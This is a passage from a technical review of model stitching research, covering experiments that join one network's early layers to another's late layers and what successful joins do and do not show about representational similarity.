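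Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test. Kotama and colleagues measured how well the stitched models predict the next token, using perplexity (lower is better). For the join after 5 blocks of Pythia, perplexity was 3.85 on instruction texts like those used to train the adapter, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia articles it was 45.0, against 11.3 for RWKV alone. A new linear map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered it to 21.7, still almost twice RWKV's figure. The correspondence the adapter learned therefore held much less well for Wikipedia articles than for instruction texts.

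Kotama and colleagues also compared all 32 × 32 pairs of layers without the adapter and found no natural pairing. CKA averaged 0.05 for layers at the same depth and 0.03 for the others, and the layer at the same depth was the most similar one in only 2 of 32 cases. The joins at equal depth worked because the researchers had chosen to align those layers, and other pairings might have worked too.

### What remains untested

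It is unclear how much of the penalty in this experiment is due to architecture. Kotama and colleagues did not test a pair of transformers or a pair of recurrent networks in the same way, and such a pair might have lost just as much. They also didn't use an untrained sender, which would show how much the receiver can do without learned features, especially after only five blocks. They trained the adapter once, on one pair of models, and did not study pairs with different depths, widths or ways of dividing text.

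For vision, the obvious test is to join a frozen convolutional network to a frozen transformer through a simple stitching layer, in both directions and at many pairs of depths, with untrained networks as controls. The fine-tuned hybrids can't replace this test. A failure would be hard to interpret, because it could come from differences between the representations or from resizing the activations.

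Training networks to be compatible would avoid that difficulty, but it addresses a different question. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) trained networks of different architectures to meet a common specification for their intermediate activations. The networks could then exchange these activations without a stitching layer fitted to each pair. Control networks showed that doing well on the task did not by itself ensure this.

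## Replacing early layers with those of a better network

In the experiments so far, a join counted as a success if it lost little accuracy. The "more is better" prediction is that some joins should gain accuracy, because a stronger network has better versions of the features that a weaker one uses. Bansal and colleagues found such gains when the sender had more training data, longer training or more channels than the receiver. Later work shows that accuracy gains can also have other causes, so a gain alone doesn't prove that one representation is better than another.

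### Why a better network might not help

A network can be accurate because of features that another network's late layers cannot use. Bansal and colleagues imagine a network trained on few images that learns only simple features, such as the presence of sky or horizontal lines, and one trained on many images that learns only complex ones, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The first network's late layers might not be able to decode the complex features.

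Suppose the receiver's early layers produce one number *u*, and its late layers answer "cat" if *u* is positive and "dog" otherwise. Because of noise, *u* has the wrong sign for 10% of pictures. A better sender might measure the same thing with less noise, so its number has the wrong sign for only 2% of pictures. Replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's then lowers the error from 10% to 2%, a penalty of −8 percentage points. If the two networks swap roles, the penalty is 8 points, because no linear map can remove the noise from *u*.

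Even a sender that never makes a mistake can increase the receiver's error. Suppose the sender's early layers produce two numbers, *p* and *q*, each either 1 or −1. The two are equal for cats and opposite for dogs, and all four combinations are equally common. The sender's late layers multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. But a linear stitching layer can only pass on a weighted sum plus a constant, such as *p* + *q* − 1, and no such sum has the right sign for more than three of the four combinations. The receiver's error therefore rises from 10% to at least 25%.

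### More data, longer training and greater width

Bansal and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. To test the effect of more data, they trained senders on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and joined each to a receiver trained on 10,000. Early layers from the 25,000-image network made the receiver more accurate. At the first few layers, all three senders did about equally well, but in the middle of the network, the senders trained on less data did much worse. They conclude that some layers are more "data hungry" than others.

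To test the effect of training time, they joined the early layers of a network after 40, 80 and 160 epochs (passes through the training data) to the late layers of the network at 80 epochs. The longer the early layers had trained, the better the stitched model did. The earliest layers stopped improving first, as Raghu and colleagues had found in 2017 with another method.

The width experiment used networks with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard number of channels. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but the reverse swap did not improve the wider network. The paper plots the gains from all three experiments but does not state their size.

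CKA was less consistent. It fell as low as 0 between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 between the narrowest and widest networks, and indicated that the 80-epoch and 160-epoch networks were similar.

Stitching can succeed even when the CKA score is near 0. Almudévar and Ortega found, for networks without convolutions, that CKA closely tracks how well a rotation and a uniform scaling can turn one representation into the other. A stitching layer can apply a much wider range of transformations, so the 25,000-image network may have features that the weaker network can use even though the overall geometry of its representations is very different. The two networks' representations would then be more loosely related than "better versions of the same representations" implies.

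Gains at middle layers are more informative than gains after the last block. A join after the last block is again little more than a linear probe of the sender, so a better network naturally does better there.

The stitching layer may have contributed too. Bansal and colleagues say they train it on the task's training set, which has 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, so it may have learned from images that the receiver, trained on 10,000, never saw. But the sender trained on 10,000 images serves as a control, because extra data for the stitching layer would help that sender as well. The advantage of the sender trained on 25,000 images over this control should therefore come from better features.

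The experiment on training time is weaker evidence. The senders and the receiver appear to be stages of a single training run, and Zhou and colleagues showed that even a short period of shared training makes two networks partly compatible without a stitching layer. The stages also differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It dropped halfway through the run and again at three-quarters, so the 160-epoch network finished with much smaller steps than the 80-epoch network. This may explain part of the 160-epoch network's advantage.

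In the width experiment, the wider sender has an advantage simply because it has more channels. The three networks have 16, 64 and 128 channels in their first layers. A stitching layer can select the most useful combinations of a wide sender's channels, but it cannot make up for the channels a narrow sender lacks. The failure of narrow senders may therefore be only weak evidence about the quality of their features. The success of wide senders is more informative, since it shows that the late layers of a narrow network can use what a wide one has learned.

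### Freeze training

If some layers need little data, one could train them on a small number of images, freeze them and use the full dataset only for the rest. Bansal and colleagues tried this, but their paper describes the test in two ways. According to the main text, they trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, trained the remaining half of the network on all the images and came within 2% of the original network's accuracy. According to the appendix, they froze only five layers, numbered 0, 1, 8, 9 and 11, and came within about 3%.

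According to the appendix, they chose these layers by joining a network trained on 5,000 images to one trained on the full dataset, in both directions, and picking the layers where the penalty was close to zero. Layer 10 may have been left out by mistake, but including it would give two early layers and four late ones, which still doesn't match the main text. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the experiment.

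In either version, much of the network needed only a tenth of the data. But freeze training is a weaker test of compatibility than stitching, because the remaining layers can adapt to the frozen ones. The paper reports no control with frozen random layers. Such layers might have done almost as well at the start of the network, since the penalty there is also low for an untrained sender.

### When only one direction works

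The width experiment is an example of asymmetry, where one network's early layers can replace another's but not the other way round. Almudévar and Ortega explain asymmetry in terms of information. Write *Z*_S for the sender's representation, *Z*_R for the receiver's and *Y* for the correct label. The sender has everything it needs to replace the receiver's early layers if

$$I(Z_R;\,Y \mid Z_S) = 0$$

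This means that the receiver's activations add no information about the label beyond what the sender's activations already provide. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a join without loss is possible exactly when this condition holds, provided that the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of their own representation and the stitching layer can be any function.

The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the sender distinguishes cats from dogs and the receiver only distinguishes animals from objects. The sender's activations contain enough information to determine the receiver's answer, so the join can succeed. If the roles are swapped, the join must fail, because the sender has lost the distinction between cats and dogs and no stitching layer, however powerful, can restore it. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing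 a signal cannot add information about its source.

Real stitching layers are limited, so Almudévar and Ortega's version of the penalty counts only usable information, meaning information the receiver can extract. The perfect sender in the earlier example carries complete information about the label, but a receiver behind a linear stitching layer can use little of it. A network can therefore be a poor sender either because it has lost information or because it encodes the information in a form the receiver can't use.

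To see how common asymmetry is, they trained stitching layers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. They stitched convolutional networks only to other convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only to other fully connected ones. The two directions usually gave similar relative accuracy, but many pairs showed large differences. Some of this asymmetry probably arises because layers at different depths have discarded different amounts of information, rather than because one network is better. Their two-way score for a pair is the lower of the two relative accuracies.

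Whether a sender is good enough also depends on how detailed the task is. If two representations are interchangeable for one task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. With the same networks, similarity was almost always at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes. A sender could therefore be worse than the receiver's own layers at naming species but just as good at recognising broader categories.

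### Two networks that improve each other

If a gain in accuracy means that the sender's representation is better, two networks should not be able to improve each other. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found a pair that did. They trained ResNet-18 networks on variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with these differences:

- Correlated: each digit has its own background colour, so both shape and colour give the answer.
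- Digit: the colours are random, and the network has to name the digit.
- Colour: the digits are random, and the network has to name the colour.
- Colour-Only: the images are plain patches of colour without any digit.

They then trained and tested every stitching layer on the Correlated images. The table gives accuracy for a join before the first residual block, averaged over five sets of networks.

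| Network | Accuracy on its own | As sender to the Digit network | As receiver from the Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Early layers from the Colour-Only network raise the Digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and early layers from the Digit network raise the Colour-Only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. Each network's representation would therefore seem to be better than the other's, which Smith and colleagues call a contradiction. They add that the Digit network's early layers improve the Colour and Correlated networks at some joins. At the join in the table, however, those layers leave the Colour network unchanged and make the Correlated network worse.

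Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%. That whole gain must come from the stitching layer. Untrained senders also raised the Digit network's accuracy. In VGG19 networks, an untrained sender raised it more than the Digit network's own early layers did, even though nobody would call random features better than learned ones.

These gains probably depend on the choice of test images. The Digit and Colour-Only networks had not trained on the Correlated images, but the stitching layer did, so it could adapt them to the new data, for instance by turning colour into a signal that the Digit network's late layers treat as shape. Another test by Smith and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained and tested the stitching layer on the Digit images instead, joining a VGG19 Digit network to itself hardly changed its accuracy, and an untrained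 sender did worse as the cut moved deeper.

In the 2021 experiments, the networks and the test images all came from CIFAR-10, so the stitching layer had to adapt much less. Wider networks also consistently improved narrower ones, and not the reverse. Smith and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't overturn the 2021 gains, but it shows that the intact receiver is the wrong baseline. A better baseline is a receiver stitched to itself or to an equally good sender, because it includes whatever the stitching layer adds.

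Even with the right baseline, two networks could improve each other without contradiction. Each join measures how well a sender's early layers suit one particular set of late layers. Network *A*'s early layers may suit *B*'s late layers better than *B*'s own do, and vice versa. The "more is better" prediction depends on a single ranking of representations from worst to best, and in that case there isn't one.

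### Foundation models with a self-stitching control

Mai and colleagues found this kind of mutual improvement among vision foundation models. As controls for each join, they also joined the sender to itself and the receiver to itself at the same layer, using the same kind of stitching layer, training and data. Besides DINOv2 and SigLIP2, they tested CLIP, which learned from about 400 million image-text pairs. The table gives accuracy on the satellite images for joins after layers 14 and 22, with one column per receiver.

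| Sender | DINOv2 (14) | SigLIP2 (14) | CLIP (14) | DINOv2 (22) | SigLIP2 (22) | CLIP (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP2 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| CLIP | 65.8 | 68.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 60.7 |

After layer 14, every join between two different networks did better than both of its controls. The extra stitching layer can't explain this, since the controls have one too. Mai and colleagues conclude that the networks have complementary strengths, which a join can combine. On three other datasets, joins between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 also beat their controls, except for two joins on aircraft photographs, which fell short of the better control by 0.5 and 0.2 points.

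When the networks are stitched after layer 22, the results look more like "more is better". Early layers from DINOv2 or SigLIP2 raise CLIP's accuracy by about 11 points over its control, while CLIP's early layers lower the accuracy of the other two by about 6 points. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP discards information the stronger receivers cannot recover, as in Almudévar and Ortega's account.

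However, the networks' ordinary accuracy would not have predicted this, since CLIP reached 46.4% on these images and DINOv2 46.7% with only a linear classifier on top. Accuracy at such a late join depends mostly on the sender, so it is weaker evidence of compatibility than accuracy at the earlier join.

A control can also be poorly trained, as DINOv2's was after layer 6, which makes it easy to beat. At layer 22 the controls are stronger, but the gains are smaller and come mostly from images that one of the two networks could already classify. With SigLIP2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, the stitched model was right on 47 images that both controls got wrong, and wrong on 40 that both got right.

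The better direction also depends on how the stitching layer is trained. In another test, Mai and colleagues used only final feature matching, the label-free first stage of their training, followed by a linear classifier. Accuracy was then close to the receiver's own, at 51% to 56% with SigLIP2 as the receiver and 43% to 51% with DINOv2. This is expected because the training rewards the stitching layer for imitating the receiver, not for improving on it. Gains from a better sender therefore appear mainly with task-loss matching.

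### Upgrading one part of a working system

Engineers often want to replace the early part of a system and leave the rest alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this in simulated driving by replacing the perception network and keeping the driving policy unchanged. Without a stitching layer, switching to a perception network trained from a different seed lowered the driving score from 98.6 to 34.9. Adding a 1×1 convolution as a stitching layer brought it back to 98.5. After a change of cameras, the same kind of stitching layer raised the score from 15.3 to 91.2.

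These joins recovered most of the old network's performance but did not exceed it. Two of the new perception networks were slightly better than the old one at drawing a map of the car's surroundings, scoring 0.604 and 0.601 against 0.593 on a measure of overlap with the correct map. Joined to the old network's decoder, they reached at most 0.575 and 0.542, so joining lowered the scores by more than the better features raised them. This is a weak test of the prediction, because the new networks were only slightly better than the old one.

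Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, replaced the vision network in two robot policies, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5. They froze everything except a small linear connecting layer and measured how far the predicted movements were from recorded ones. Compared with each policy's original vision network, the best replacement raised the error by 30–32% in SmolVLA but lowered it by 42–43% in π0.5.

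A control similar to self-stitching reverses both conclusions. When Zeng and She ran the original vision networks through the new connecting layer, the error rose by 45–56% in SmolVLA and fell by 50–52% in π0.5. Compared with that baseline, the best replacement improved SmolVLA and made π0.5 slightly worse, so the large gain in π0.5 came from the new connection rather than from better visual features.

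The four replacement networks also ranked differently in the two policies. SigLIP was the best in SmolVLA. In π0.5, DINOv2 was slightly ahead on one set of tasks and SigLIP on the other, but both margins were smaller than the differences between repeated runs. RepViT, the smallest of the four, was the worst in every case. A poor sender may be poor for many receivers, but which good sender works best depends on the receiver.

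Results from language models give little support to the idea that early layers from a stronger model improve a weaker one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps to join models of different sizes from the same family, in both directions. It found that the worse model, usually the smaller one, consistently limited performance. If this holds even when the larger model supplies the early layers, then the smaller model's late layers limit performance.

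*BridgeKV* (2026) describes a system where a large language model reads a text and a small one writes the answer using the large model's stored activations. With Llama models of 8 billion and 1 billion weights, a linear stitching layer scored 64.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and adding a nonlinear correction raised this to 67.0. The linear map was therefore nearly as good as the best alternative, but finding out whether having the large model read the text helped would require a comparison with the small model working alone.

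Systems built to save computation often use the opposite order. Sanyal and colleagues always take the early layers from the smaller network, because Pan and colleagues found that this order gave more stable training and better results. These systems fine-tune the joined networks, which lets the late layers adapt to weaker features, so their results do not directly contradict the 2021 experiments.

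More training can make early layers worse for a particular ability. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers. The two versions start from the same weights, so the experiment joins them without a stitching layer. In a model called Apertus, replacing the first 8 of the original's 32 layers with those of the fine-tuned version abolished its ability to discriminate in a test about authorship. The joined model did worse than the fine-tuned model, so part of the loss may come from a mismatch between the two versions that a stitching layer could have corrected.

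## What a successful join shows about two representations

A successful join shows that a simple map can turn the sender's activations into input from which the receiver gets the right answers on the test images. Bansal and colleagues went further and concluded that the two networks have learned essentially the same representation. Later experiments cast doubt on this conclusion, because joins can also succeed between networks that respond to quite different features of an image.

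### Three meanings of "similar"

Suppose that in a collection of pictures every ball is red, every box is blue, and balls and boxes are equally common. The sender's early layers detect colour. They output *h*, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and *d*, which measures how dark the colour is. The receiver's early layers detect shape. They output *k*, the number of corners, which is 0 for a ball and 4 for a box, and *m*, the size of the object. The receiver's late layers output "box" if *k* is greater than 2 and "ball" otherwise.

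The two networks measure nothing in common, yet a linear map joins them perfectly:

$$k = 2 - 2h$$

This gives 0 for every red picture and 4 for every blue one, so the penalty is zero. The join works only because *h* and *k* both depend on the class. Whether the two representations count as similar depends on what the word means:

- Usable by the same later layers: the receiver can do its task with the sender's activations. The stitching penalty tests this, and here the answer is yes.
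- Alike in geometry: pictures that lie close together in one representation lie close together in the other. CKA tests this. If *d* varies as much as *h*, *m* varies as much as *k*, and darkness and size are unrelated to each other and to the class, CKA is 0.5.
- Carrying the same information about the input: anything one can work out about a picture from one set of activations, one can also work out from the other. Here the answer is no, because the sender's activations reveal darkness but not size, and the receiver's reveal size but not darkness.

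Given a picture of a red box, the intact receiver counts four corners and outputs "box", while the stitched model outputs "ball". The penalty can't reflect this difference because the collection contains no red boxes. CKA also depends on the choice of pictures. If the networks produced only *h* and *k*, CKA would be exactly 1 on this collection.

Almudévar and Ortega define "the same information" precisely. With *X* for the image and *Z*_S and *Z*_R for the sender's and receiver's activations, the condition is

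$$I(X;\,Z_S \mid Z_R) = I(X;\,Z_R \mid Z_S) = 0$$

Two representations can contain the same information about the image, so that knowing either one leaves nothing more to learn about the image from the other. Almudévar and Ortega prove that such representations are interchangeable for every task whose answer depends only on the image, if the stitching layer can be any function. But representations that are interchangeable for a task may not contain the same information, because they can agree on everything relevant to the task and keep different irrelevant details.

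Their measurements fit this. For each pair of layers, they measured how much of each representation's variance a map from the other could explain. As that share approached 100%, the probability that relative accuracy exceeded 95% approached 1. But many pairs with a low share also had high relative accuracy.

Under this definition, any two layers that discard nothing carry the same information about the image, even if one of them belongs to an untrained network. Smith and colleagues therefore use "information" more narrowly, to mean the patterns in the input that a network relies on, often called cues. In their example, a network that recognises birds by shape differs from one that recognises them by plumage, even if the two are equally accurate.

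### Similar geometry guarantees a good join, but not the reverse

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved a result that links geometry to stitching. Let *D* be the average squared distance between the receiver's own activations and the best linear approximation to them from the sender's activations. This is the error that remains after direct matching. Let κ be a limit on how much the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference, so that two inputs a distance *r* apart never produce outputs more than κ*r* apart. If *R* is the intact receiver's average squared error, the best stitched model satisfies

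$$R_{\text{stitched}} \;\le\; R + \kappa^2 D + 2\kappa\sqrt{D\,R} \;=\; \left(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

In the proof, the root-mean-square gap between the stitched model's output and the receiver's is at most κ√*D*, and the gap between the receiver's output and the correct answer is √*R*. The stitched model's root-mean-square error is therefore at most √*R* + κ√*D*. For example, with *R* = 0.04, *D* = 0.01 and κ = 1, this bound is 0.3, so the mean squared error is at most 0.09.

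With κ = 10 the limit rises to 1.44, which would usually be useless. κ can be large when many layers follow the join, so the guarantee is weakest for early joins. Mai and colleagues saw this kind of magnification in foundation models joined at early layers.

Insulla and colleagues express *D* through a form of kernel alignment, the family of measures to which CKA belongs. Unlike CKA, their form ignores how strongly each feature varies in the sender. Adding noise coordinates to the sender, as in the earlier thought experiment, lowers CKA. But a linear map can discard the noise, so *D* stays at zero and the guarantee holds in full.

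Insulla and colleagues also note that representations can be similar by the stitching test without being similar in alignment. In the balls and boxes example, suppose the receiver's output is (*k* − 2)/2, which is −1 for a ball and 1 for a box, so that κ = ½ and *R* = 0. The sender's activations determine *k* exactly but contain no information about size, so *D* is the variance of *m*, which is 4. The bound allows a squared error of up to 1, the same as always answering 0, but the actual error is zero because the late layers never use size.

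They also prove a version of the earlier point that a join just before a linear output layer is a linear probe of the sender, regardless of the two representations' geometry.

### Digits without digits

Smith and colleagues tested whether a successful join means that two networks rely on the same cues. In the coloured-digit experiment, the networks that had learned colour raised the accuracy of the Digit receiver at all five joins. By the usual standard, a network that classifies by colour was therefore similar to one that classifies by shape.

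However, the receiver could have been using information about shape that survived in the colour networks' activations. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on ordinary greyscale digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. They then trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone, so the receiver had to answer "7" for the colour that stood for 7. Accuracy was 100% at every join.

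An untrained sender also reached 100% at every join, and so did the digit network joined to itself. Ten plain colours are so easy to tell apart that almost any network's activations separate them, so the result doesn't show any special compatibility between the two trained networks. The experiment does show that late layers trained on digits can give the required answers when the input contains nothing they learned to recognise.

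In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself, using one set of images but shifting every label by one, so that a picture of a 0 had to produce the answer "1". The network's activations for a 0 and a 1 must differ for it to tell them apart. The late joins still succeeded, while the early ones lost some accuracy. So at late layers, a stitching layer can make the representation of one thing stand for another.

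Another experiment restricted the stitching layer by penalising large weights. With a mild penalty, joins from a colour network to a digit network still reached at least 99.9% accuracy everywhere. A stronger penalty damaged several of these joins, but it also damaged joins from the colour network to itself, so tightening the limit did not separate joins between different networks from joins within the same one.

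### Random noise and birdsong

For the most striking "sender" in the paper, Smith and colleagues used random numbers instead of a network. For each class, they drew a random list of numbers of the same size as the activations at the join, then made a cluster of many examples by adding a little noise to the list. They fed the examples through a stitching layer into a trained receiver. The correct answer for each example was the class of the list it came from. This worked with the Digit network, so they repeated it with 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

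In another test, the sender was an ImageNet network and the receiver was a ResNet-50 that recognised ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. Ten ImageNet classes were paired arbitrarily with the ten birds, and the stitching layer had to map photographs from each class to the name of its paired bird.

Two further tests used a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2019. Local texture no longer reveals the class in its images, so a network has to use shape. The table gives accuracy for joins before each block and before the final classifier, along with the baseline that Smith and colleagues used.

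| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77% | 4.11% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.40% | 19.00% | 25.00% | 46.20% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39% | 58.61% | 61.53% | 65.31% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61% | 11.23% | 17.60% | 30.26% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |

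From block 3 onwards, the ImageNet receiver classified random noise more accurately than it classifies photographs. This is possible because the noise task is easier. The noise clusters hardly overlap, whereas photographs of similar dog breeds look alike.

The birdsong result is weaker than it looks, because the join beats the baseline only when placed just before the final classifier, where it amounts to a linear probe of the ImageNet network. A score of 88.40% there means that the network's final features separate ten ImageNet classes, which isn't surprising. When the join was placed before block 1, 2 or 3, accuracy was 15% to 25%, compared with 10% for guessing.

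Smith and colleagues also found a qualitative version of the same result with autoencoders. When they connected an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, the joined network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

### The clustering account

Smith and colleagues think these joins succeed because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer. It makes no difference whether the clusters are based on colour, shape or nothing at all. In the balls-and-boxes example, the sender has two clusters, *h* = 1 and *h* = −1, and the stitching layer sends them to 0 and 4.

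Stitched accuracy fell as the clusters of noise widened and overlapped more. It was 99.7% at a spread of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. The receiver, a digit network, had 98% accuracy on its own, so adjusting the spread can make the noise look better or worse than the receiver's own early layers. This confirms that clustering is enough for a successful join, but it doesn't establish that clustering is why trained networks can be joined in practice.

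One good reply on behalf of the 2021 results is that most of these tests change the task. In the original experiments, the sender, the receiver and the stitching layer all learned from the same kind of images with the same classes, or at least the stitching layer learned the receiver's own task. Here the stitching layer learns to label colours with digits, noise with ImageNet classes or photographs with bird classes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they left the original setting deliberately, because they needed to exclude any leak of the receiver's usual cues. Only their coloured-digit experiment stays close to that setting.

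The other reply is that the noise failed at the first two joins, where accuracy was below 5%. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have fixed this, since they trained the stitching layer for only 20 epochs and did not tune the settings. But if the failure is real, perfect clusters are not enough to make a receiver work when nearly all its layers remain, and trained senders, which succeed at those depths, must supply something more.

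### Which depths are still good evidence

Success at the earliest joins is little evidence of learning, because an untrained sender also succeeds there. Clustered noise succeeds at later joins, so success at those joins might reflect only clusters. It is unclear whether a successful join is good evidence of similar learned representations at any depth.

The middle layers probably qualify, because clustering can explain a success only if the sender's activations are already clustered by class at that depth. With simple images they always are. When Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to an untrained ResNet-18, accuracy on plain colours was 100% at every depth. On greyscale digits it was 97.9% before the first block and still 82.9% before the classifier. With photographs, however, a linear probe does badly at the early layers of even an excellent network. If the classes are still mixed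 together at the stitching layer, a linear map can't separate them, so the receiver's later layers have to do so using finer features from the sender.

This suggests that a join is convincing only if an untrained sender fails at the same depth and a linear probe of the trained sender still scores well below the stitched model. Many of the middle joins in the 2021 experiments may meet both conditions, but the paper doesn't report the comparison for each join. No one in this debate has run both the noise test and the untrained-sender test on the same ImageNet receiver, which would show how wide the useful range is.

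Smith and colleagues see their successful joins with untrained senders as further support for their view, and point out that the 2021 paper never required the control for stitching. That is a good reason to require it, since the control would have shown that the colour-patch experiment was uninformative. A comparison that passes the control deserves more weight.

Even a convincing join in the middle layers doesn't show that two networks use the same cues. One network may pass on information about textures and the other about outlines. If textures and outlines are correlated in the test images, the late layers may be able to use either. Checking whether the cues are the same requires a different way of training or testing the stitching layer.

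### Matching the task or matching the activations

Balogh and Jelasity blame task-loss matching. They compared it with direct matching, which ignores the labels, and applied two sanity checks to each. When a network is compared with itself, each layer should be most similar to itself. When two networks differ only in their seed, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The table shows how often each measure picked the expected layer in the CIFAR-10 networks from the different-seed tests.

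| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, other seed | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random pick | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

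Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself. Training started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is joined to itself. Training on the task must therefore have moved the stitching layer away from a perfect match.

However, the check selects only the best-scoring join, so tiny differences can change the result. If six joins all reach about 100% relative accuracy, which one ranks first is a matter of chance. The failure shows that stitching accuracy can't identify corresponding layers, but not that any particular successful join is spurious. This is expected, since Hernandez and colleagues found that a late layer can replace many earlier ones. Every measure also did badly at matching layers between different transformers, so the results in that column are weak evidence about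 task-loss matching in particular.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations unlike any the receiver normally gets. Hernandez and colleagues had raised the same possibility but couldn't settle it. Balogh and Jelasity tested it by training a separate detector network for each layer to distinguish the activations that CIFAR-10 images normally produce there from those produced by unrelated images. They measured how well each detector could tell stitched activations from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

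After task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1, even where the stitched model was very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In the transformers, and in the later layers of the ResNets, even joins between corresponding layers produced abnormal activations. After direct matching, the activations looked normal whenever accuracy was high.

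An abnormal activation isn't always a sign that the receiver is being fooled, though Balogh and Jelasity describe it that way. In the earlier example with two neurons, one of the working matrices produced activations that differed from the receiver's own only in a direction that has no effect on the late layers. The detector reacts to any difference, whether or not it affects the receiver's output, so its scores show that the match is inexact but not that the answers are right for the wrong reason.

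The exceptions support the 2021 claim about random seeds. When Balogh and Jelasity joined early layers of two ResNets at the same depth, the stitched activations looked normal and accuracy stayed high. At these layers, two networks with different seeds are similar by a stricter standard than the stitching penalty.

They recommend direct matching as a compromise between function and geometry. In one test, they degraded a representation by keeping only its strongest directions and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. In another, they checked whether the score followed differences in probe accuracy between layers and was unaffected by differences in seed. Across two architectures and three datasets, the rank correlation for direct matching, scored by accuracy, was 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. For CKA, it was 0.63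 to 0.90 in the first and 0.86 to 0.99 in the second.

Direct matching would not detect the problem with the balls and boxes, though. On that collection, the best map from the sender's activations still gives *k* = 2 − 2*h*, and the stitched model is right every time. If two cues always occur together in the images used to train a stitching layer, no target computed from those images can separate the cues.

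### Training on images the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the training images. Their invariance-aware stitching, the stricter test mentioned earlier, is named after the invariances of the sender, meaning the changes to an image that leave its activations the same. The method has four steps:

1. Take a training photograph and record the sender's activations at the join.
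2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels, in 200 small steps, until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the photograph. To the sender's early layers, the two images are now nearly identical. Repeat this for every training photograph.
3. Show the constructed images to the intact receiver and record how it responds. Train the stitching layer on the constructed images to reproduce that response.
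4. Test the stitched model on ordinary photographs, and compare its class probabilities with the receiver's, image by image.

The stitching layer learns a good map if the receiver ignores the same things as the sender, but not if the receiver relies on something that the constructed images lack. In the balls-and-boxes example, the image built to match a red ball would be red but might not contain a ball. The receiver's corner count for that image would be unrelated to the class, so the stitching layer could not learn to map red to 0 and blue to 4.

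The stitching layer's training target has to come from the receiver. If the target were the photograph's label, the layer's inputs and targets would be almost the same as in ordinary stitching, so it would learn almost the same map. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained on labels as a check, and the constructed images gave much the same results as ordinary photographs. The images had therefore kept the information the sender uses to recognise the class.

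They compared three kinds of target: the receiver's final class probabilities, its activations at the join, and its activations at both the join and several later layers. They proposed the third themselves and call it functional latent alignment.

They then joined four senders to one ResNet-18 receiver trained on CIFAR-10, chosen to be less and less like it:

- the receiver itself
- a network trained from a different seed
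- a network trained with SimCLR
- a network trained on images with an added coloured pixel whose colour gave away the class

The last sender had learned a shortcut. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images without the pixel, it did only slightly better than guessing, so it can't have learned much about animals or vehicles. For this sender, the stitching layer trained on images with the pixel, so both networks could use the cues they had learned.

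Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at the deep layers for all four senders, whichever target it used, so even direct matching did not reveal the shortcut there. Under invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell with depth, more steeply for each successive sender in the order listed, and it quickly dropped to chance for the shortcut sender. The same trend appeared in the other architectures and on ImageNet-100.

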